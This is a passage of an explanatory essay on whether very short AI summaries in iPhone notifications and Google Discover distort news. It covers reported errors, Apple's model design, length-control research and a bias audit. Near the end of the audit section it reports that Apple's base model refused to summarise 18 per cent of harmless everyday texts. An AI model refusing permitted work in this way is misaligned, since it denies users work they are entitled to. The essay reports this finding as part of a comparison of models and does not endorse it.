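# Very short AI summaries in notifications and headlines: does brevity make them misleading?

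## What are AI interface summaries, and what has gone wrong with them?

An AI interface summary is a short text that a phone, app or website shows above or in place of the original message or article. The summary is written by a language model, a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. A summary of a news story appears beside the publisher's name or logo, although nobody at the publisher wrote or approved it.

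Notifications are the most familiar place for these summaries. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, an iPhone can condense a long notification, or a stack of several, so users can "scan them for key details". Apple also puts a summary of unread messages under each conversation in the phone's Messages list. In news feeds, the main example is Google Discover, which Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google Discover*, describes as a personalised feed of articles, videos and posts that needs no search query. It appears under the search box in the Google app and on Google's mobile homepage. People who type a query often see AI Overviews, the written answers that Google has placed above its search results since 2024. Google is also testing a search page with an AI-written description for every result, according to *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (*Columbia Journalism Review* [CJR], 2026).

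AI Overviews can run to a paragraph or more. The others have a much smaller length budget, which is the most words or characters that the display or the model's instructions allow. On a lock screen the budget is roughly one sentence, even when the summary covers several alerts. One iPhone summary of three BBC alerts had 19 words, with four for the first story. A summary of three *New York Times* alerts had 11 words, with two for the first story. Google Discover's budget was at first even smaller. Hollister (2025), in *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense*, found Google reducing stories to titles of four words or fewer.

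### The basic terms

The source text is whatever the model receives to summarise. On an iPhone, this is normally the publisher's alert, which is already a summary of the article. In December 2024, the BBC sent a 19-word alert that began "CEO shooting suspect Luigi Mangione in angry outburst outside court" and went on to mention his fight against extradition to New York. Apple's software reduced it to a false four-word summary, "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

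The compression ratio is the length of the summary divided by the length of the source text, here 4/19, or about 0.21. If the source were a 600-word article, the same four-word summary would have a ratio below 0.01. The ratio therefore means little unless we know which text the model summarized.

A summary is faithful if the source text supports every statement in it. In a publisher's 15-word headline, Hyundai and Kia were "lapping the competition" as their share of the US market reached a record. Google's title for the story, "Hyundai, Kia gain share", omits the record and the country but is still faithful.

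A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source text or the facts do not support. One example is the summary's claim that Mangione had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC's alert contained no such claim, though it did contain his name and the word "shooting".

Misleading omission is harder to spot. It means leaving out something so that a literally true summary leads readers to a conclusion the source does not support. Google's title "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", about two rival makers of graphics chips, suggested that AMD had announced a groundbreaking new product, as Hollister complained. The story was about a single German retailer that had sold more AMD units than Nvidia units within one week, so the title was true only of that shop's sales. A checker who compares each statement with the source will catch the Mangione line at once but may well let the AMD title through.

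Some errors are close to the border between omission and hallucination. "Netanyahu arrested", from a story about an arrest warrant, counts as a hallucination because it is false, even though it looks like an omission of the word "warrant".

An extractive summary copies words from the source, and an abstractive one uses new wording. When a writer at The Verge, a technology news site, reported that a "cheat on everything" AI tool had not helped him cheat on anything, Google Search listed the piece as "'Cheat on everything' AI tool". That summary is purely extractive but omits the writer's finding, so copying words from the source does not prevent misleading omissions. Another Verge headline, "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". This one is abstractive, since the article never used that phrasing, according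 to Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It's Testing Them In Search*.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple released Apple Intelligence, its suite of AI features, for recent iPhones in autumn 2024. The suite included notification summaries. These were on by default, as MacRumors noted in *Apple Faces Criticism Over AI-Generated News Headline Summaries*, but owners could turn them off.

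The first widely reported error dates from 21 November 2024. An iPhone combined three *New York Times* alerts into one summary that opened with "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had actually reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. A journalist at ProPublica, a US investigative newsroom, drew attention to the summary on the social network Bluesky. The evidence is thin. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot, and the *New York Times* declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

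The Mangione summary followed in December, the week Apple launched the feature in the United Kingdom. Luigi Mangione was under arrest for the murder of Brian Thompson, the head of the US health insurer UnitedHealthcare. The false line appeared under the name of BBC News, followed by two accurate items on Syria and South Korea. The BBC complained to Apple and asked it to fix the problem. A BBC spokesperson said audiences had to be able to trust anything carrying the BBC's name, including notifications. Apple declined to comment.

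Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom organisation, then called on Apple to remove the feature. In a statement quoted in 9to5Mac's *Call to ban Apple Intelligence summary feature after Luigi Mangione error*, RSF argued that generative AI was too immature to produce reliable information for the public and should not be on the market for such uses. Vincent Berthier, who heads RSF's technology desk, called false information under a news outlet's name "a blow to the outlet's credibility".

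BBC News described two more errors, both from Friday 3 January 2025, in *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*. Littler had won his semi-final at the PDC World Championship the night before, but Apple's summary stated that he had won the championship, hours before the final began. Later that day, some users of the BBC Sport app read that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the summary appeared to come from a story about the Brazilian player Joao Lucas Reis da Silva. The other items that the BBC checked in each summary were correct.

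Apple first responded formally the following Monday. It said that the features were in beta, meaning still in testing, and that the summaries were optional. It promised a software update within weeks to make clearer when the text on the screen was a summary, and it asked users to report anything unexpected. Berthier objected that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users", BBC News reported in *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. The National Union of Journalists and Alan Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, wanted the feature removed. Rusbridger called it "clearly not ready".

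By 16 January Apple had given in and switched off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, the next update to the iPhone's operating system. By then journalists and others had also posted examples of faulty summaries of alerts from Sky News and the *Washington Post*. Apple described the suspension as temporary and said it was working on improvements. The phone went back to showing the original text of news alerts, cut off if necessary, which designers call pass-through. Other kinds of app kept their summaries, which now appeared in italics.

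The BBC welcomed the decision and said it looked forward to working with Apple on the next steps. RSF said Apple should not bring the feature back until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Taken literally, this was a call for a permanent ban, because no company could meet that condition. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, told BBC News in *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* that, short of human oversight, firms had no systematic way to guarantee that a model would never hallucinate.

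Apple brought news summaries back for test users during the iOS 26 beta and for everyone with the public release in September 2025. Users now had to get past a warning when they first turned the summaries on, and each one carried a line naming Apple Intelligence as its author. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had also kept improving the underlying models, but Apple explained little about what had changed. The only evidence on whether the improvements worked is one writer's impression. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, Ryan Christoffel recalled about one inaccurate summary a week across all his apps under iOS 18 and none since news summaries returned. He also looked for public complaints about the new version and found none.

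Under iOS 27, released in September 2026, owners still turn summaries on in the settings and choose which apps they apply to, and Apple's guide contains no separate rule for news. iClarified's *iOS 27 Release Notes* (2026) list no change to news summaries, but they do list a new feature that combines related alerts from the cameras, locks and other devices in a person's home into a single summarised notification.

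### Google's titles in Discover and Search

Google began testing AI summaries of articles in Discover in mid-2025 and AI headlines late in the year. Hollister, a senior editor at The Verge, published the first detailed account on 2 December. Besides the AMD title, he had seen "Steam Machine price revealed", but Valve had not revealed a price for the Steam Machine, its games console. The original headline, from the technology site Ars Technica, only warned readers not to expect it to be priced like a console.

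Other titles were more confusing than false. PC Gamer, in *Google's toying with nonsense AI-made headlines on articles like ours*, compared some of its own headlines with Google's versions. A story about the developer of the game *Schedule 1*, who had planned to turn it into a farming game if the online shop Steam rejected it, became "Schedule 1 farming backup". A story about *Baldur's Gate 3* players who had found a way to build an army of unkillable children became "BG3 players exploit children". Hollister granted that some titles were fine, including the Hyundai one and "Origami model wins prize".

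Google first described this as "a small UI [user interface] experiment for a subset of Discover users". Its spokesperson said the new design changed "the placement of existing headlines". That is hard to reconcile with the Steam Machine title, which was not Ars Technica's headline.

In January 2026 Google gave a different account, telling The Verge that the titles were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". Google said the feature was meant to help people explore topics that several websites had covered. In the full statement, which 9to5Google printed in *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a 'feature' because they 'perform well'*, Google said each title drew on several sites and did not reword any single article's headline.

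This has some truth to it. Android Authority, in *Does this headline even matter?* (2026), accepted that Google was not, strictly speaking, replacing individual publishers' titles, and explained how to tell the cards apart. A card for one publisher's article has that outlet's name and a Follow button. A "trending topic" card has no Follow button, and at the top it has up to three icons and a label such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the title opens an AI-written summary, but the large picture comes from the first outlet listed, and tapping it opens that outlet's article. Someone scrolling past sees one picture, one prominent name and one headline, and will reasonably assume that outlet wrote the headline. Hollister made the same complaint, and CJR added that the titles often link to just one story.

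Google's reply also changes what counts as the source text. If the model works from a dozen articles, a title can be faithful to one of them and contradict another. This may have happened in the worst of the January examples, which Hollister (2026) described in *Google won't stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. Google put the title "US reverses foreign drone ban" on a card that linked to a PCMag article, which mentioned that claim only to deny it. The US Commerce Department had dropped its own plan to restrict foreign drones only because another agency's action had made the plan redundant. PCMag's writer also warned that other outlets had run misleading headlines on the subject, and Google's model may have drawn on one of those. Nobody outside Google can check, but if so, the title was faithful to part of its source text even though it was false and contradicted the article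 it linked to.

By then the titles were no longer limited to about four words. Hollister saw less outright nonsense, but errors continued. "Steam Machine price & HDMI details emerge" was as untrue as the shorter version. Some longer titles were accurate but stale, such as "ASUS ROG Ally X arrives", about a device released in 2024. The improvement is weak evidence about the effect of length, because Google was also showing him more of the publishers' own headlines, and he attributed part of the improvement to that.

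In March 2026 The Verge reported that Google had been rewriting some headlines in ordinary search results, including the two used above as examples of extractive and abstractive summaries. Google confirmed a small test, which also covered websites other than news sites. According to 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI*, the aim was to match titles better to what people had typed. Google added that if it ever launched something based on the test, it would not use a generative model to create headlines. In April it told CJR that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments in future.

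Google has altered page titles in Search for years with rule-based software. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of more than 80,000 page titles that found Google had changed 61 per cent of them, and a follow-up that found 76 per cent. This older system is extractive, meaning it takes its words from the page's own title, its headings or the text of links, so it cannot make up a title like "Marketing Teams at it Again".

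Google has since gone further in Discover. In September 2026 it was testing a "Dive deeper" button that opens an AI overview of a topic instead of the publisher's page, as Sharma (2026) reported in *Google Discover now wants you to read and see less*. An internal Google plan describes a feed that could brief people on events nobody has covered yet, according to Southern (2026) in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About*. Readers would then have no article to compare the summary with.

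### Failures without a rate

All of these cases became public because someone noticed an error, took a screenshot and posted it. They show that such errors happen in products from two of the largest technology companies, but not how often. People don't post correct summaries, and they probably don't post most misleading omissions either, since a reader has to open the article to discover that anything is missing. The drop in reports after iOS 26 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The summaries may have improved, or people may have lost interest in looking for errors.

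The Mangione and Littler summaries each had one false item out of three, but we can't use them to estimate how often such summaries are wrong, because they became news for containing a false item.

The companies are in a position to know more. Neither Apple's user guide nor its statements to the BBC give an error rate, and in January 2025 Apple had not even disclosed how many reports of faulty summaries it had received. Google's statements on Discover refer to user satisfaction, but a reader who believes a false headline may be satisfied with it. Outsiders would struggle to measure the error rate on iPhones because, as the BBC pointed out, most people's summaries are probably unique, since each phone combines the alerts it has received.

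In April 2026 the *New York Times* found that one in ten answers in Google's AI Overviews, a related product, was wrong, according to CJR. AI Overviews are much longer and answer a question, so that error rate doesn't necessarily apply to a four-word title.

The cases also don't isolate a cause. The Mangione summary was very short, but it also came from a particular model, which had only a 19-word alert to work from and had to fit two other stories into the same line. Google's Discover titles were just as short, but Google says they drew on a whole set of articles. "Hyundai, Kia gain share" and "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" are both four words long, and only the second is false. So a four-word limit does not make every summary wrong, but it may make errors more likely or force out the detail that keeps a true statement from misleading. The question is how much of the distortion comes from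 the short length itself, and how much from choices that Apple, Google and others could make differently: which model writes the summary, what text it receives, and what the screen shows when a few words aren't enough.

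## How does a model turn an article or a stack of alerts into a few words?

Apple has published a good deal about how an iPhone generates its summaries, while Google has revealed little about its Discover titles except that they draw on a range of sites. We can therefore trace only Apple's system from the first alert to the finished summary, though with some gaps.

### From the alerts to the model

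The phone first sorts alerts into groups, each from a single app. In an early test version, the settings described the summary feature as covering "direct messages and groups of notifications", according to an August 2024 MacRumors article reprinted by rtenews.vercel.app (2024). Ten messages from a family chat probably share a subject, but three alerts from the BBC may be about unrelated stories.

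The model then receives the text of those alerts. Courier, a company that sells notification software, says the model reads each alert's title and body and rewrites them. Apple's 2024 technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, lists the input as emails, messages and notifications, either one at a time or in stacks. Neither source describes the phone opening the article behind a news alert.

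An alert is already a headline. An editor has cut the article to a line or two, and the model shortens that again. Editors write for people who roughly follow the news, so they leave out what those readers can fill in themselves. The BBC's alert about Luigi Mangione opened with "CEO shooting suspect", which could grammatically mean a CEO who is shooting a suspect. Anyone who knew that the head of UnitedHealthcare had been killed wouldn't notice that reading. The full article would also have made the meaning clear, but the model had only the alert's 19 words. Nobody outside Apple knows whether this phrase caused the error.

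If the input lacks detail, the model can't supply it from memory either, because its training data ends before the events it has to summarise. Apple (2025) also warns that its on-device model is "not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge".

### A small model with an add-on for summaries

Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Computers often store each parameter in 16 bits, which would take up about 6 gigabytes, too much for a phone that also has to run everything else. Apple's 2024 model averaged 3.7 bits per parameter, or about 1.4 gigabytes, mainly by making large blocks of parameters share a table of 16 values. The 2025 model used 2 bits per parameter.

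Compressing the model lowers its quality somewhat, and Apple recovers most of the loss with adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change what the model does without altering its original parameters. Where the original model multiplies by a grid of numbers W, the adapted model uses W + BA, in which B and A are two much thinner grids. If W has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, it contains 9.4 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 98,000 at the thickness Apple prefers. The phone can therefore keep several adapters and swap them as needed. After the 2025 compression and repair, Apple measured a loss of about 4.6 per cent on a mathematics test and a gain of 1.5 per cent on a general knowledge test, neither of which involves summarising.

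Summaries have their own adapter because Apple found that the base model was good at summarising in general but did not reliably follow the exact specification. Apple's staff collected emails, messages and notifications from public datasets, suppliers and colleagues, and had a larger model on Apple's servers summarise each one. They then used simple rules to remove summaries with the wrong length, format or point of view, and other models to remove harder cases, such as summaries that did not follow from the source text. Apple trained the adapter on the roughly one in ten that remained. It also added examples to stop the small model from answering a question in a message instead of summarising it. The 2025 model also had an adapter for summarising, according to *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

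The faithfulness filter screened the examples used to train the model. Apple's report also describes checks that run while the model is in use, but these screen for harmful content. Good training examples make a faithful summary more likely, but nothing in the system Apple describes would stop an unfaithful one from reaching the screen.

Before launch, Apple (2024) tested the quality of 750 summaries for each kind of input. Trained graders on its own staff rated them for readability, completeness, faithfulness, instruction-following and harm. A summary counted as good only if it was good on all five, and as poor if it was poor on any one. For notifications, 74.9 per cent were good and 10.0 per cent poor. So at most one in ten was poor for faithfulness, although milder exaggerations may have ended up in the neutral group. This isn't an error rate for news, because the sample covered many kinds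 of notifications. Apple also acknowledged, half a year before the BBC's complaint, that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance".

In June 2026 Apple announced a third generation of its models, built with Google. AFM 3 Core still has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, and it runs only on Apple's most capable chips. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core to its 2025 predecessor on 45.6 per cent of text prompts and the predecessor on 23.3 per cent. Apple gave separate results for dictation and synthetic voices but none for summaries, and it did not say which of the two models writes them.

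### Keeping to a few words

Apple's model gets a written instruction as well as an adapter. In summer 2024, users found a set of these instructions in the files of a test version of macOS 15.1, Apple's operating system for Mac computers. AppleInsider's *Discovered Apple Intelligence prompts show Apple's attempt at preventing AI disaster* reports that they set limits of 10 words, 20 words or three sentences, depending on the task. For messages, the limit is ten words, written as clauses instead of complete sentences. For stacks of notifications, the model should keep names, places and dates and focus on the topic that all the notifications share. This suits a family chat, but three unrelated news stories have no common topic, so the instruction is of little help there and may even make the model more likely to connect them. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models,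 at first took the instructions as evidence that Apple was not using adapters for these tasks, then added that it may use both together.

A model asked for a ten-word summary may write more. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) asked two models with 7 billion parameters each to summarise 176 news texts in ten words or fewer. Falcon kept to the limit for 16 per cent of the texts and MPT for 3 per cent. Both models date from 2023 and are far weaker than today's, but the experiment shows why developers looked for more reliable ways to control length.

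One method is to put examples of the right length into the prompt. In *Considering Length Diversity in Retrieval-Augmented Summarization*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4 examples of a fixed length and then had it shorten sentences of about 24 words. Its summaries averaged 10.6 words when the examples were ten words long, and 6.8 words, about a third too long, when the examples were five.

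Training a model on short summaries controls length better than only showing it short examples. In *REFEREE*, Sclar, West and colleagues (2022) first tried examples alone, with a version of GPT-3. Examples 0.2 to 0.4 times the length of the original sentence produced summaries that averaged 0.59 times its length. With somewhat longer examples, a third of the summaries were no shorter than the original. The researchers then used GPT-3's summaries to train a model one-sixteenth its size. Over three rounds, they kept only summaries that were short enough and that an automatic checker judged to follow from the source, lowering the length limit each time. The small model's final summaries averaged 0.46 times the original length, and the checker passed 89 per cent of them, against 76 per cent of GPT-3's longer ones. Apple uses much the same method, filtering a large model's summaries for length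 and faithfulness before training a small model on them.

A third method, constrained generation, interferes with the writing itself. A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and gives every possible next token a probability. Huang and colleagues made the program take the five likeliest tokens at each step, continue the text from each of them by up to 32 tokens, and see whether the result stayed within ten words. It then picked the token with the highest value of

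log P + λh

where P is the probability of the text so far, h is a score for meeting the length limit, and λ sets how much length counts. Together with the written instruction, this raised Falcon's success rate from 16 to 73 per cent and MPT's from 3 to 53 per cent, and human raters found no significant change in faithfulness. The result was worse when Huang and colleagues used the search but left the limit out of the instruction. The faithful share of Falcon's summaries was then only 48 per cent, against 79 per cent with the instruction alone. For MPT the figures were 79 and 86 per cent. A limit may do less damage if the model can plan for it, though two weak models and 176 texts are not much to go on.

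Apple offers app developers a related tool called guided generation, which guarantees the format of the model's output but not its accuracy.

Models may miss length targets partly because they misjudge how long their own text is. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write 1,000 summaries of 100 to 400 tokens and asked each model how long its own summaries were. The estimates got worse as the texts got longer, and of the two Qwen models they tested, the one that estimated better also kept closer to its targets. The models judged short texts fairly accurately, so miscounting probably explains less of the error in a ten-word summary than in a page-long one.

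Very short limits are also hard because small overruns matter more. Two extra words hardly matter in a 200-word summary but are a fifth of a ten-word one. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) found that even the strongest models of the time struggled with strict limits, but that models did better when they wrote a countdown alongside the text. In *Plan-and-Write* (2025), the model similarly counts its words as it goes, then tidies up the text afterwards. Xiao and colleagues instead had an outside program insert the running total at the end of each sentence, which works well for reports but doesn't help with a single-sentence notification.

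Screens limit how many characters a summary can have, but models follow word limits more reliably than character or sentence limits, according to a rule that *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) drew from tests on GPT-5. A designer with room for 40 characters therefore has to ask for fewer words than would fit, or cut off any text that runs over.

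Once the model has finished, the phone replaces the alerts with the new text, under the app's name and icon. On an iPhone 15 Pro, the 2024 model wrote 30 tokens a second, so a 20-word summary took about a second, and no one saw it before the phone's owner did. Since iOS 26, the phone has shown a warning to people who turn on news summaries that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines", according to Ars Technica, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds*.

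The wording of a summary probably gives readers little sign that it is wrong. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) put short factual questions to the version of Apple's model that app developers can use. They then trained a program to tell the model's confident wrong answers from its confident right ones, using 15 features that a user can see, such as length, hedging and readability. The program scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These were answers to questions, but a four-word summary offers even fewer clues.

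### The kinds of error

Researchers who study faithfulness classify the errors in summaries. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025), for instance, describes how to insert five kinds of error into accurate summaries to train a model to detect them. A predicate error gets the action wrong, an entity error gets the person or thing wrong, and a circumstantial error gets the time, place or manner wrong. A linking error connects two statements incorrectly, and an out-of-context error adds something with no basis in the source. The failures in real products only partly fit these categories.

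"Netanyahu arrested" is a predicate error that replaces a warrant with a later step, the arrest. Apple's summary about Luke Littler similarly turned a semi-final win into a championship win. Summaries of news alerts are prone to this error because many alerts report one step in a longer process, such as a charge, a bid, a committee vote or a provisional result.

The summary "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" kept the shooting but changed the victim to Mangione, whom the alert had named as the suspect. The Nadal summary replaced the subject of the story with a more famous tennis player.

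Negations and hedges are short and easy to drop, and dropping one can reverse a statement. Google's headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" contradicted the linked article, and its "Steam Machine price revealed" turned a warning about the price into an announcement.

Lost scope is harder to notice, because the shortened statement may still be true of some cases. Do and colleagues print an example in which the source sentence reported falling child mortality but added that rates were "still high in some parts of the world". The model's summary was "Child mortality rates are dropping". The dataset's own reference summary, against which they scored the model, was identical. Another pair in the dataset reduces a four per cent fall in Spanish exports of fresh produce, in one quarter of 2009, to "Spanish exports fell". A program had produced these reference summaries from headlines and opening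 sentences. A model trained on such examples learns to drop the scope, and doing so raises its score on the usual measures. None of the five planted errors covers lost scope, unless the shortened statement has become false.

When a model summarizes a stack of alerts, it can wrongly merge separate items, a risk that single alerts don't have. A collection of odd summaries by writers at The Verge, reprinted by techyes.pages.dev (2024), includes one that read "10 or more people detected at Front Entrance", based on alerts from a journalist's home camera. There was no crowd, and the model had probably added up separate sightings of a few people. Another summary combined two unrelated notifications and gave a developer the impression that Shortcuts, Apple's automation app, would get no new features.

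Finally, the source may be ambiguous, and the model picks one meaning. The comedian Nikki Glaser "killed" as host of the Golden Globes, meaning she was a great success, but Apple's summary suggested that someone had killed her, according to Gadget Hacks, a minor technology site. A model that has only the alert can't open the article to check, as an editor could, so it must either keep the ambiguity or guess.

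### The AI Forensics audit

In February 2026, AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates algorithms, audited how often the model guesses and in which direction. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* puts the number of summaries at more than 10,000, but also says that one of the tests used over 70,000 scenarios.

In the first test, the researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories that mentioned the main character's ethnicity. They made four versions of each story, changing only the ethnicity, and had Apple's model summarise each version ten times, for a total of 8,000 summaries. The model kept the ethnicity in 53 per cent of summaries about White characters, 64 per cent about Black characters, 86 per cent about Hispanic characters and 89 per cent about Asian characters. Even if every summary is accurate, someone who reads hundreds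 of them will learn the ethnicity of most Asian people in the news but only about half of the White people.

In a smaller test on 200 real BBC headlines, Apple's model kept women's first names in 80 per cent of summaries and men's in 69 per cent, and it more often referred to men by surname alone. This comparison is weaker because the headlines about women and men covered different events.

The largest test used scenarios in which two people had different jobs, such as a surgeon and a nurse, and a "he" or "she" could refer to either. The summary tied the pronoun to one of them in 77 per cent of cases. Of those choices, 67 per cent followed gender stereotypes, such as taking "she" to be the nurse and "he" the surgeon. The pattern closely tracked the share of women in each job in the United States.

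The last test in AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) used 900 scenarios to extend this to eight other characteristics, including age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. One text said that one of two clients had tested positive, without saying which, and mentioned that one of them was gay. Apple's model attributed the positive result to the gay client. In its summary of another ambiguous text, it identified the panellist of short stature as the one who didn't know the subject. It produced an unsupported link of this sort in 15 per cent of cases, and 72 per cent of those links matched a common prejudice.

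The researchers then gave the same scenarios to Gemma3-1B, a Google model with a third as many parameters as Apple's. It invented links in 6 per cent of cases, and 59 per cent of those links matched a prejudice. Across 900 scenarios, that is roughly 32 invented links that matched a prejudice, compared with 97 from Apple's model.

A tight length limit makes it harder for a summary to preserve ambiguity, because that often means mentioning both people, and leaving one out is the easiest way to save words. But the limit cannot explain why "White" disappears much more often than "Asian" from summaries of otherwise identical stories. Each is one word, so that preference comes from the model. The comparison with Gemma suggests that how often summaries invent details also depends on the model, and that a small model need not be as bad as Apple's. This evidence would be stronger if we knew that both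 models wrote equally short summaries, since a longer one has more room to mention both people.

However, the audit is poor evidence of how often iPhones get things wrong in daily life. According to AppleInsider, AI Forensics acknowledged that its texts were "synthetic constructions designed to probe specific bias dimensions" and that real messages may contain fewer ambiguous pronouns. AI Forensics also reached the model through Apple's tool for app developers. Pandey and colleagues say this tool provides the general base model, without the adapter that Apple trained for summaries.

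Pandey and colleagues also tested the same base model on 310 everyday texts, including emails, news and technical questions. Another language model judged 86 per cent of its summaries faithful, compared with 81 per cent for Google's Gemma-3-4B, 74 per cent for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and 68 per cent for Mistral's Ministral-3B, which are all about the same size as Apple's model. On the deliberately ambiguous texts, Apple's model had done worse than a smaller rival. It also refused to summarise 18 per cent of the everyday texts, though they were harmless, while the other three models never refused. Apple does not let outside developers use the version with the adapter, so how it would do on either test is unknown.

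## Must a summary of a few words distort its source?

A better model than Apple's would presumably make fewer of these mistakes. But some distortion might remain however good the model was, because an article doesn't fit into four words. "Distortion" here could mean leaving things out, saying something false or misleading readers. A very short summary always leaves things out. Its writer can always avoid falsehood, and whether it has to mislead depends on the story, the reader and the exact number of words.

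### How much a few words can carry

The argument that loss is unavoidable starts from the fact that there are far fewer possible short summaries than possible articles. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization* (Arda and Yener, 2025) uses a collection of about 300,000 news articles, which average about 800 words and draw on a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. That vocabulary allows 100,000⁴, or 10²⁰, strings of four words and 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings of 800 words. Most strings of either length are gibberish, but the gap is so wide that a huge number of possible articles must share each possible four-word title.

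A title of a few words has to leave out detail, even though 10²⁰ strings would be plenty to give every article ever published its own title. Suppose a news event could have turned out in 20 independent yes-or-no ways, such as whether the police made an arrest or whether anyone died. The story then has about a million possible versions. If English has 1,000 sensible four-word lines about the event, at least one line has to cover more than 1,000 versions, and a reader who sees only that line can't tell which of them happened.

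A computer could get round this with a codebook. If the sender and receiver both have a numbered list of all the articles, a short number identifies one of them exactly. Readers have no such list, so a summary has to make sense on its own. Arda and Yener point out that only the size of the compressed version matters in ordinary data compression, whereas in a summary the wording matters too.

Information theorists describe the trade-off between length and loss with the rate-distortion function, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1959:

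R(D) = min I(X;Y), over all ways of summarising for which E[d(X,Y)] ≤ D

X is the article and Y is the summary. The mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much a reader learns from the summary about which article it came from. It is zero if every article gets the same summary. The function d gives each summary a penalty for distorting its article, E takes the average over all articles, and D is the highest average penalty allowed. R(D) is the least information the summaries can carry while keeping the average penalty at or below D.

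Arda and Yener adapted the function to text, dividing it by the average length of the articles to get a compression ratio. They proved that no summariser with an average distortion of at most D can have a lower ratio. If summaries may fall short of the length limit, the bound loosens by one symbol over the whole batch. The proof relies on the limited number of possible summaries of a given length, which caps the information a summary can carry. If keeping the average distortion to D requires more information than that, the distortion must be higher than D.

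The paper's smallest example has four equally likely texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and four permitted summaries, 0, 1, 00 and 111. Each text has one perfect summary, with a penalty of 0, and the penalties for the others range from 1 to 5. A summariser limited to one digit can achieve an average penalty of 0.75. With up to two digits it can achieve 0.25, and with up to three it can achieve zero. If it gives every text the summary 0, the summaries carry no information and the average penalty is 1.5.

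Arda and Yener also estimated the curve for 11,490 real news articles and ran three summarising models on them. The summaries ranged from half the article's length to about a hundredth, or roughly ten tokens for an average article. The curve was a plausible lower limit for the models, though it was less accurate where distortion was low. Their penalty was the distance between two lists of numbers, one representing the article's meaning and the other the summary's. This single score doesn't distinguish a false summary from an incomplete one, so we need a different penalty to learn whether short summaries must be false or misleading.

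### What counts as distortion

*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) measures distortion as the percentage of questions about a document that its summary leaves unanswered. By that measure, any four-word summary of a normal article does badly. The story behind "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" reported which card had sold well, against which rivals, in which shop and over what period. Four words can't hold all of that, however good the model. But publishers' own headlines also do badly by this measure, so omission alone is a poor reason to call a summary distorted.

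If d penalises only false statements, the result reverses. "Something happened" is true of every news story. A program could put those words above every article without penalty, and because they never change, they would carry no information. Arda and Yener proved that the required ratio falls to zero once the permitted distortion reaches the score of the best single summary for all texts, and here that score is already zero. So no length limit forces a writer to say something false, as long as it leaves room for a vague phrase.

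Real summaries can say more than that, though some barely do. A colleague of Hollister's at The Verge wrote a story about "How Microsoft's developers are using AI", which Google cut to "Microsoft developers using AI". The shortened headline is true but tells readers almost nothing they didn't know. Sclar and colleagues require accuracy and trade length against the amount of information kept. When people rated 100 samples for faithfulness, the small model's summaries scored 0.835 out of 1 and GPT-3's longer ones scored 0.825. The shorter summaries were no less faithful in that test, but whether models generally make more errors when told to be brief is an empirical question.

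A penalty closer to what people mean by "misleading" would compare what a reader concludes from the summary with what the source supports. Vague summaries do fairly well on this measure, because a reader who learns almost nothing forms few false beliefs. Each specific detail tells the reader more but may also suggest something the source doesn't support, and a short summary often has no room for the words that would prevent this. So a writer limited to four words may have to choose between saying very little and risking a wrong impression.

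*A Mathematical Theory of Pragmatic Information* (2026) proposes a more forgiving penalty, based on what the recipient does after reading. Errors that don't affect the recipient's action aren't penalized, so a summary may need much less information. "Dinner moved to eight" leaves out who moved it and why, but everyone will still arrive on time. This approach suits family messages better than news. One person may see "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" while choosing a graphics card and another while thinking about buying shares, so nobody can know in advance which omissions are harmless.

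### What readers fill in

A true summary can mislead because readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how people draw such conclusions in ordinary talk. He argued that they normally expect each other to cooperate by following four groups of maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the occasion requires and no more (Quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, orderly and brief (Manner). Listeners assume that the speaker is following these maxims and work out what the speaker must think if so. Grice called such a conclusion a conversational implicature.

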